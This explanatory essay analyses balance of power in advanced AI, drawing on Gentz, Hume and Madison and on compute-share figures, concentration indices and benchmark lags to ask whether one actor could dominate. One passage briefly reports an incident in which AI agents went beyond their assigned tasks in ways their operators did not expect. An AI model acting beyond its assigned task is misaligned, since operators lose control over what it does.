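# Balance of power in advanced AI: broad access and regulation as ways to prevent concentration of capability

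## What a balance of power in AI means

A balance of power in artificial intelligence (AI) is a distribution of AI capability in which no single company, government or other actor can dominate the rest. The phrase comes from the study of relations between states. People who work on AI adopted it because they worry that one developer or country might get so far ahead that nobody could check it. An actor is any company, government, alliance or other group that can direct AI systems as one decision-maker. Its AI capability is what it can get done with the AI it controls, which depends on how good its models are and how much computing power it has to run them. The most precise version of the idea is that no actor should ever hold more AI capability than all others combined, a point called the majority threshold.

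### Between states

In the older idea, states with no government above them each keep enough strength, alone or with allies, to stop any other from ruling the rest. *Balance of Power*, an article in the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, collects the classic definitions. The jurist Emer de Vattel wanted an arrangement in which no state could dictate to the others. Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian diplomat, wrote in 1806 that no state must ever be able to "coerce all the rest put together". The majority threshold roughly expresses Gentz's maxim as a number.

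A balance of power does not require equality. In a passage reprinted in the anthology chapter *Friedrich von Gentz*, Gentz complained that readers took the image of a pair of scales too literally and imagined diplomats measuring out equal portions of land, people and wealth. Large and small states can coexist as long as the small ones can join forces.

Gentz also set a stricter condition than the majority threshold. A majority of the other members, and ideally just one of them, should be able to stop a state that breaks the rules. Suppose four actors hold 45, 20, 20 and 15 per cent of some total. The largest holds less than half, so the other three can outweigh it, but only if they all act together. If one stays out, the remaining two hold at most 40 per cent, which is less than the largest holds.

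States often fail to unite against a stronger one. David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power*, described how Athens kept supporting the weaker side, backing Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory and then switching to Sparta. Rome's neighbours, by contrast, never united against it, and several helped as it defeated them one after another. Hume thought that a simple treaty between Carthage and Masinissa, a neighbouring king who sided with Rome, would have kept the Romans out of Africa. So a balance depends on what the weaker parties notice and do, as well as on how much power each party has. EHNE, a digital encyclopedia of European history, defines it as a "collective vigilance" towards any state that seeks the force to impose its will on all the others.

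Writers on the balance of power disagreed about how other states may respond to one that grows strong without attacking anyone. Vattel held that an increase in power by marriage or inheritance never justifies war by itself. The Britannica article likewise rules out war over growth through good laws and industry, but allows neighbours to keep watch and tighten their alliances. Gentz, by contrast, wanted other states to use every political means to reduce the power of any state that became able to defy them all, even by accident and without violence. The disagreement matters for AI because a company that pulls ahead may well have done so simply by building better models.

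### Inside a state

In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 during the debate over the proposed US constitution, James Madison argued that written limits would not be enough to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He thought the people who run each branch also needed the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, he wanted to split it into two houses. The federal system added a further check by dividing power between the national government and the states.

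Madison also considered a safeguard in which a ruler independent of society would protect the weak from the majority. He thought it precarious because such a ruler might instead help the majority oppress the weak, or turn against everyone.

His checks work under a shared constitution, backed by elections and courts. Countries have no such framework above them. Both situations arise in AI, because companies in one country are subject to the same government, while the United States and China have no common authority that could restrain either of them.

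Madison called these devices "auxiliary precautions" and wrote that the primary control on a government is its dependence on the people.

### Why AI raises the question

That dependence has always been practical as well as electoral. Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are stronger, and answered that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Even a despot such as a Roman emperor, who could force his subjects to obey against their will, had to persuade the guards who enforced his orders.

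In August 2026 Dean Ball argued in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that AI may break this dependence. Ball is Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI (Agenda Pública, 2026), but the essay gives his own views, not the company's. In his account, governing means controlling force, which has required soldiers and police, a large bureaucracy to support them, and taxes on what people earn and produce to pay for it all. Each of these depends on the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Ball expects that autonomous machines may soon do the work of soldiers and police, that software could run much of the bureaucracy, and that a state might draw its revenue from data centres instead of human labour. Its rulers would then have little reason to bargain with the public. He warns that elections might carry on as usual while people lost any real say.

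In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs apply similar reasoning to the people near the top. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and company leaders have relied on boards and senior executives. A leader with loyal AI systems could need these people much less.

How far the argument applies depends on how complete the automation is. If people still have to build, power and repair the machines, they keep some leverage, perhaps a lot. Hume's own example also shows that the old check was never strong, because an emperor with a contented guard could do more or less what he liked to everyone else. Full automation would remove even the possibility that the guard deserts. Restraint would then have to come from other actors with enough AI of their own to resist, which is how the argument about labour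 leads to the idea of a balance of power.

### Three goals under one name

People who call for a balance of power in AI can mean at least three things by it.

The narrowest goal is to keep every actor below the majority threshold. In principle, one can check this by counting, and it allows a lot of inequality. Such a limit on capability directly addresses only the first of the three parts into which Stead and Hobbs divide extreme concentration: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it.

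Ball endorses the broader goal of preventing domination. He wants a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". The words "small set" matter because two companies with 35 per cent each are both well under half, but together they outweigh everyone else. Domination also depends on more than shares. Rome's neighbours might have been able to stop it together, but they never tried. An actor with a third of all capability might dominate if the others cannot cooperate, or if it controls something they all need. If defence is easy, even an actor with slightly more than half might fail to dominate. This goal is realistic but vague, because Ball does not say how to tell when an actor has become able to dominate.

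The most ambitious goal is to spread capability as widely as possible. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, comes close to it. He wants to give everyone superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and to reach a balance of power "that favors individuals". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Yet he does not want an equal spread. He writes that those who defend society against criminals and terrorists must always have more resources, and that with more compute they will get more intelligence out of the same models. This is awkward for his position because, if capability depends on compute as well as on models, everyone could have the same model while one actor with most of the world's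 chips was above the majority threshold.

Ball rejects the most radical decentralisation. He notes that the American founders took their images of balance from Newton's astronomy, and that a solar system has a central sun, planets and moons rather than evenly scattered rocks. His main reason is that power would not be in the right balance if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people. He adds that some dangers may arise without any malicious person, and cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not expected. But he would also consider it a failure if individuals lacked broad access to AI and control over it.

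These writers agree with Madison that a benevolent guardian is no substitute for a balance of power. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself, however good its character. Zuckerberg likewise argues that a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things.

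### Who holds AI capability

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the resulting concentration of power, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

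These companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model can count as frontier before its developer releases it, so the public may not know how far ahead the leading company is.

A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, modify it and keep using it regardless of what the developer later decides. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and others can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can change the terms or cut off a customer's access. Segal warns that companies could use this power against weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

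Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An actor with more compute can run more copies of a model at once. A few firms supply most of it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* adds the Dutch firm ASML, which has an effective monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A chip supplier can hold power without running much AI itself, because it can cut off supply to others.

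*Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Control over AI's physical inputs is already far more concentrated than the economy as a whole.

Governments can regulate companies, buy from them or try to coerce them. Segal sees no stable balance between American AI firms and the state. His example is a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran. In China, he writes, the Communist Party clearly controls the technology firms.

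Users are the people, businesses, and governments that rely on AI others have built. They far outnumber any other group, but they seldom act together, and those who use closed models have access to AI capability on terms the developer sets.

### Two routes

Broad access is meant to prevent concentration by putting capability in more hands. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, describes the company's choice as one between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He wants to get general AI to as many people as possible. Developers can do this by publishing a model's parameters or by offering a cheap service, two methods that give users very different amounts of control. Meta's plan relies mainly on a service, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to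 pay for more compute.

The regulatory approach uses law to stop any one actor from monopolising AI capability. It includes competition law, duties to share, licences, tests before release, limits on development and agreements between countries. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes three proposals that the heads of leading AI companies made in June and July 2026. Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with legal power to block releases, modelled on American aviation regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive frontier models up to 30 days before release. Altman proposed an international forum, led by Washington, that would set standards and make access to the technology conditional on meeting them. Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's industry ministry, objects that the companies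 have designed their own regulators. Amodei's tests would look for dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control, and would affect the balance of power mainly by determining who may release which models.

Many proposals, including Altman's, combine broad access with regulation. Ball wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations wherever possible, but would allow narrow collective action against a small class of serious risks. Even Zuckerberg, who warns that restricting capabilities leads towards centralisation, wants frontier developers to give the government versions of new models to review during training.

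## How to measure who holds how much capability

The majority threshold turns the idea of a balance into arithmetic. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the shares of all AI capability that n actors hold, so that the shares add up to 1. An actor with share s outweighs everyone else combined when s is greater than 1 − s, which means when s is greater than 1/2. So no actor outweighs the rest as long as

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≤ 1/2.

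Only the largest share matters, and at most one actor at a time can break the condition. The calculation is trivial once the shares are known. Finding them requires deciding what to count and which companies or governments to treat as a single actor, and those choices greatly change the result.

### Majorities, concentration and coalitions

The dividing line could also be set somewhere other than half. Scholars of international relations call a system unipolar when one state has more capability than the others can counterbalance, but they disagree about where that begins. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* describes a rule that British strategists used at the end of the nineteenth century, which required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as the second and third navies combined. A country can meet that standard with well under half of the total. For example, it could have 30 per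 cent of the world's naval power if the next two had 15 per cent each, even though all the other navies together would have 70 per cent. The British rule makes sense for a leader that expects to fight at most two enemies, while the majority threshold is relevant if everybody else might join forces.

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The index depends on the whole distribution, so it can be lower when one actor passes the threshold of outweighing all its rivals together than when none does. If two actors hold 50 per cent each, the index is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and neither outweighs the other. If one actor holds 52 per cent and 48 rivals hold 1 per cent each, the index is only 2,704 + 48 = 2,752, so a regulator who tried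 only to lower the index would prefer this situation even though the leader outweighs all its rivals together.

The index can still sometimes show whether anyone holds a majority. A score of 2,500 or less means that no one does, because a share above 50 per cent contributes more than 2,500 by itself. A score above 5,000 means that someone does, because if no share exceeds 50 per cent, the sum of the squares cannot exceed 50 × 100, or 5,000. For scores in between, it is necessary to check the largest share directly.

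Neither measure accounts for alliances. The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to study weighted voting, does. To calculate it, one lists every coalition that holds more than half of the total and marks each member whose departure would end the coalition's majority. An actor's index is its share of all the marks. If three actors hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two of them form a majority, and both members of each pair are essential. When all three join, no member is essential. Each actor therefore gets two of the six marks, so by this measure the actor with 2 per cent has as much power as either of the others.

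In the earlier example of four actors with 45, 20, 20 and 15 per cent, the Banzhaf index gives the largest actor half of the voting power and each of the others a sixth, so the actor with 15 per cent has as much power as those with 20. An actor with 52 per cent has all the voting power, whatever alliances its rivals form. The index thus gives the same result as the majority threshold when one actor has a majority, and adds detail when none does.

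A weakness of the calculation is that it gives every coalition the same weight, while real actors have friends and enemies. Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson (1979), in *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era*, distinguished polarity, the distribution of power among states, from polarization, the tendency of states to cluster around the most powerful ones. Other scholars had conflated the two. The actor with 2 per cent has a third of the power only while it can choose its partner. If it is permanently tied to one of the large actors, that bloc has 51 per cent and the other large actor has no power.

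### What to put in the total

All of these formulas need a single quantity to divide up. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* points out that scholars who study states have no settled way to combine population, wealth, technology and armed force into one score. In 1937 the United States had 35 per cent of world manufacturing, more than the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan combined, but scholars class the system of that time as multipolar. The article classifies states by military strength and treats industry as latent power, which a state can convert into military strength but may not have yet.

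Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, narrow the measure differently. They study contests over who leads the world economy, so they look at the capacity to act at long distance, which for centuries meant navies and more recently has included aerospace weapons. A large army that cannot leave its own region counts for little in their measure.

The right measure of AI capability depends on the risk in question. Someone worried about cyberattacks would count something different from someone worried about control of the economy. Whatever the purpose, compute can be added up in a way that model quality cannot. A company with two million identical chips has twice as many as a company with one million, and everyone's chips sum to a world total. Nearly all the available estimates of shares are therefore shares of compute, which measure the resources for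 producing AI capability more than the capability itself.

### Compute by owner

The most detailed public figures on who owns AI chips are in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

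Nobody keeps a public register of chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It starts with the revenue that chip vendors report, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue among the likely customers, then adjusts the split slightly based on each company's spending on capital equipment. It runs simulations to allow for uncertainty and reports the median.

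By this method, Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPU chips. The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together had 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

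No single company has close to half of the world's compute, but three together could. If Google has 25 per cent and the five companies have 71, the other four have about 46. The two largest of those four must then have at least 23, so together with Google they would have at least 48 per cent. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone above two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. Meta and Oracle together would then have at most about 4 per cent, but Meta's main AI laboratory alone seems to have used around 5 per cent. Perhaps their figure covers only compute in commercial clouds.

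The ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though it doubts that smuggling could account for the millions needed to close the gap. Vendors also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so weeks or months may pass before the chips are used. A significant minority of the world's chips belongs to owners whom Epoch AI does not identify.

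The H100-equivalent measures what a chip could do under ideal conditions. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Two data centres with the same rating may therefore do quite different amounts of work, and China's share of usable computing power is probably somewhat lower than its rated share.

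### Compute by user

Ownership figures also barely include OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers, whoever owned it. The shares in the last column are based on its median estimates.

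| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

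The estimate for OpenAI is the best grounded because OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For the others, Epoch AI relies more on financial filings, analysts and its own study of large data centres. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI laboratory. Google, for example, also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers.

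Even so, none of the five would have a majority of their combined total at any values within these intervals. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its interval and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, it would have 44 per cent. The same calculation gives OpenAI 42 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the medians is about 2,220, which is low enough by itself to rule out a majority at those values.

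OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have 54 per cent of the five-company total. If the companies formed coalitions, the Banzhaf index would give OpenAI and Google DeepMind two-sevenths of the power each, and Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI one-seventh each, even though Anthropic uses almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI. This is only an illustration, since nothing suggests that any of these companies will pool their models, but it shows how little the ranking in the middle of the table may matter.

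The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world's stock, the total was around 20 million, of which the five used roughly 30 per cent and OpenAI about 9 per cent. The other chips were running other companies' models, recommending videos, selecting advertisements, doing scientific work or waiting to be installed. It is unclear how many of them an actor could redirect to advanced AI in an emergency. Google could presumably move some of its chips from advertising to Google DeepMind much faster than OpenAI could find a new supplier.

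Whether a chip's owner or its user controls it depends on their contract and on what would happen in a dispute. During a lease, the customer decides what the chips do, but an owner who can end the lease at short notice has a veto. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a directly competing AI developer, as its user. The site therefore adds to SpaceXAI's total in a count by owner and to Anthropic's in a count by user. Adding the two counts together would count the same chips twice.

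### Compute by country

Counting by country changes the answer. The five American companies hold 71 per cent of compute, so the United States, if treated as one actor, would hold a majority even without the smaller American owners, and would have held one for years.

The United States is one actor only to the extent that its government can direct what these companies do with their chips. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it cannot easily do so at present. But in a crisis, a government can gain control of chips it does not own by passing laws, requisitioning equipment or threatening to withhold contracts. The United States therefore seems to have the means to become an actor above the threshold if its government ever takes command of the industry. By the same reasoning, China is one actor with about 5 per cent, and probably a more unified one.

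An older dataset gives different proportions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public information about some 500 large AI systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent. Companies' share had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but believed that the overall distribution was still broadly representative. Epoch AI's later figure of 5 per cent for China casts doubt on that. A fall in China's share may explain some of the difference, but uneven coverage probably explains more. For instance, most of Google's TPUs are missing from the older data because Google publishes so little about where it installs them. The dataset is much more useful for tracing how industry overtook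 governments and universities than for measuring who holds capacity today.

Pilz and colleagues also assigned each system to the country where it is located, whereas the ownership data go by the owner's nationality. American companies often build data centres abroad, where the host government has some control because it can send inspectors or cut the power. The ownership figures do not reflect this control.

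Cross-border renting also makes capability harder to measure. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese users will get the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign cloud services in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures put China's own chips at roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If both estimates are about right, renting doubles the compute available to China. But someone else controls the rented chips, so a Chinese company could suddenly lose access to them.

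The most concrete recent evidence about China comes from satellite images of one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where the company runs chips of its own design. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked mainly at cooling equipment, because AI chips produce a lot of heat. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had so few cooling towers. In the other two they found four suitable buildings, and from the type, size and number of cooling units they estimated that these could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four buildings were in operation, as shown partly by water vapour above one tower and blurred colours around the moving fans on others.

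They then worked out which chips the buildings probably contain from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

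This compares only two sites, and a country could have a large total spread across many medium-sized ones. Horinger is probably among China's largest, though Cottier and Bye think that two others match or slightly exceed it. The national ratio is about the same, since Chinese companies have 5 per cent of the world's compute, which is about 7 per cent of what the five American companies own. The gap in new production looks just as wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth of the compute that Nvidia does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now. American export controls are one reason for the gap.

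### Why benchmark scores do not add up

Compute does not measure the quality of the models, which is usually measured with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. These scores can rank models, but they cannot show what share of total capability each one represents.

A model's test score does not depend on how many copies are running. An actor that runs a million copies has the same score as an actor that runs one, although it can do a million times as much work. Adding up different companies' scores is also meaningless, because three companies whose models each solve 60 per cent of a test may all solve the same 60 per cent, leaving 40 per cent that none of them can solve.

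Another reason is that the size of a gap depends on the test and on which score counts as zero. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example from distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities cheaply. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.9 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3 for R1 itself. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 33.8 against 71.5. The small model's score was therefore 86 per cent of R1's on MATH and 47 per cent on GPQA. GPQA offers four possible answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. If one counts only the points above chance, the small model's 47 per cent falls to 19.

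Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes training for the tests harder and the ranking of models more reliable. But these scores, like temperatures, cannot be meaningfully added up, so they cannot be used to calculate each actor's share of total capability.

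### Months of lead and hidden models

The gap between two models can also be measured in time, as the lag between when the leading model reached a certain level and when a rival's model reached it. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points, and it makes sense for any benchmark that both models have been tested on. Like a score, though, a lag does not give each developer's share of capability, because a six-month lead is worth little when progress is slow and a great deal when it is fast.

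For broad access, the most important lag is between closed and open-weight models. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this lag as roughly constant on its capabilities index, even though the gap in training compute between the two groups had grown. Other developers can sometimes follow quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. One of these was DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1.

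The lag between open and closed models depends partly on which companies choose to publish their models' parameters. Many of the companies that do are Chinese and have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But the lag would shrink immediately if a company near the frontier began to publish its best model, and grow if the best open developer stopped publishing, even if no company's ability to build models had changed. Meta has gone back and forth on whether to publish its models.

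Unreleased models cause a more serious problem. Outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use, so their measurements of the frontier leave out unreleased models. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model and keeps it for h months before release, and an open developer later finishes an equally good one and keeps it for k months. If the releases are L months apart, the models were finished L + h − k months apart. For example, if the releases are six months apart, and the closed developer kept its model for four months and the open developer for one, the real lag is nine months. During those four months, the leader could use the model for its own work while everyone else was comparing older ones. Epoch AI also notes that frontier companies could limit their strongest models to selected customers or keep them to themselves, partly to stop others from distilling them. In that case h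 has no upper limit, and the measured lag could stay constant while the real one grew.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, proposes measuring separately for each group how long it would take to gain access to an adequate substitute for a particular capability. A well-funded group can develop a model, steal one, distill one or buy access through an intermediary. Each route has some chance of succeeding in a given month, and the group needs only one to succeed. In Commey's simplest model, the rates of the routes therefore add up, and the expected waiting time is one divided by their sum. A small organisation that can only wait for a public release has a single route and a longer wait. Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the task, since a model may be good enough to find a software flaw but not to repair it.

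On this view, there is no single lag between open and closed models. The waiting times of a little over a year in Commey's paper are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

### Usage and research work

Usage seems to be the most direct measure of what AI does in the world, but good data on it are scarce. The most convenient public source is OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and counts the tokens (small pieces of text) each one handles. Chinese models are among the most popular there, but Epoch AI calls this picture "kinda misleading" because most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably do not go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users want to switch between models, and they may care more about price than other people do. Its counts also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and they give a token of small talk the same weight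 as a token of chip design.

Even perfect usage figures would be hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether a customer's use counts as the customer's capability or the company's. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving them and doing research. Because users decide what to ask for, one could assign the serving half to them, which would lower OpenAI's own share of the world's compute from about 9 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. But OpenAI could turn the service off and use the same chips for its own purposes. Usage shares are probably best as a measure of dependence, since they show how many people a company could cut off.

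Research work may be the most important thing to measure when predicting the future balance of capability, because it determines who will have the best models next year. Both people and AI systems do this work. Salaries are a rough guide to the quality of the people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI thinks the richer companies probably have the best researchers. For the work done by AI, the best available proxy is a company's research compute, since the same chips run both the experiments and the AI systems that help design them. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the advantage from using AI in AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. Companies publish very little about it, and an outsider who counts chips cannot tell whether a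 company uses them well.

### How close anyone is to half

The largest company is well below half on every measure for which numbers exist. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI uses about 28 per cent of the compute used by five leading developers. None of the five meets even the old British naval standard of matching the next two rivals combined, since OpenAI uses less than two-thirds as much compute as Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. A single holder has a majority only when the count is by country, and that majority is large.

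These are shares of compute, and a company with better models gets more useful work from each chip. If an actor with a share c of compute gets q times as much useful work from each chip as everyone else does, its share of all useful work is qc / (qc + 1 − c), which is more than half when q is greater than (1 − c)/c. To reach half, Google, with a quarter of the world's compute, would need models three times as productive as everyone else's and would have to use all its chips for them. OpenAI would need a factor of about ten against the whole world, but only about 2.5 against the other four developers in the table.

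A 2.5-fold difference in efficiency is plausible. Epoch AI thinks that distillation alone may cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though it mostly helps the companies that are behind. If a leading developer had a much better model that it had not released, it could hold close to half of the capability among the five without anyone outside knowing. The formula also assumes that weaker models can do the same work as strong ones if they have enough chips, which is false for some tasks. If only one model in the world can find a certain kind of flaw in a computer system, its owner has all of that capability, however small its share of the chips.

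The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. Less than a year later, Colossus 2 alone had about 1.1 million, and SpaceX was renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old table of shares describes an industry several times smaller than today's.

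## How one actor could outgrow all the others

No company holds close to half of the world's AI capability today. To pass half, a company would have to grow faster than its rivals for long enough, or take control of capability that others have built. This section starts with growth because the arguments about it are more developed and some can be checked with numbers.

### When a lead compounds

In a December 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, attributed concentration to returns to scale. If an actor with twice a rival's resources makes exactly twice as much progress, the ratio between them stays the same. If it makes more than twice as much, the ratio rises, which gives it a bigger advantage the next year.

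The effect can start very small. Suppose a leader has 200 units of resources, each of four rivals has 100, and each rival adds 10 in the first year. If the leader adds 20, it keeps its third of the total. If twice the resources bring 2.2 times the progress, it adds 22, and its share rises from 33.3 to 33.5 per cent. If the same relation holds at every size, the leader needs almost 40 years to reach half of the total, or almost four if the whole process runs ten times as fast.

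According to Buterin, two things have held leaders back. Large organisations are inefficient, so doubling their resources may bring less than double the progress, which would let followers gain on the leader. Technology also diffuses, meaning that knowledge of it and control over it spread from leaders to others. Followers can then cheaply copy discoveries that the leader paid for.

AI may weaken one limit on an actor's growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that ten people working as a team produce less than ten times what one of them could produce alone. AI that lets each researcher think, read and write ten times faster avoids that loss. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has.

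Buterin worries about the second brake, diffusion. He argues that products now spread the ability to use a technology without spreading control over it, and he wants policies that force more diffusion. Closed AI models fit his description, because a billion people can use one without learning how to build the next.

### What rivals can copy

Some of the knowledge still gets out. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and a public release shows other developers that an idea works and is worth pursuing. Customers can also distil a closed model by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, and that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Selling the use of a model therefore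 gives away part of its capability, which Buterin's distinction between use and control somewhat understates.

These spillovers probably do not let a developer overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows such a gap without closing it, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller, and a model usually needs its own large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy other developers' results.

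The leaders also learn from others by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring from smaller laboratories. Some shared ideas help the leaders more than they help smaller developers. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a larger fraction of compute the more compute a developer uses for training.

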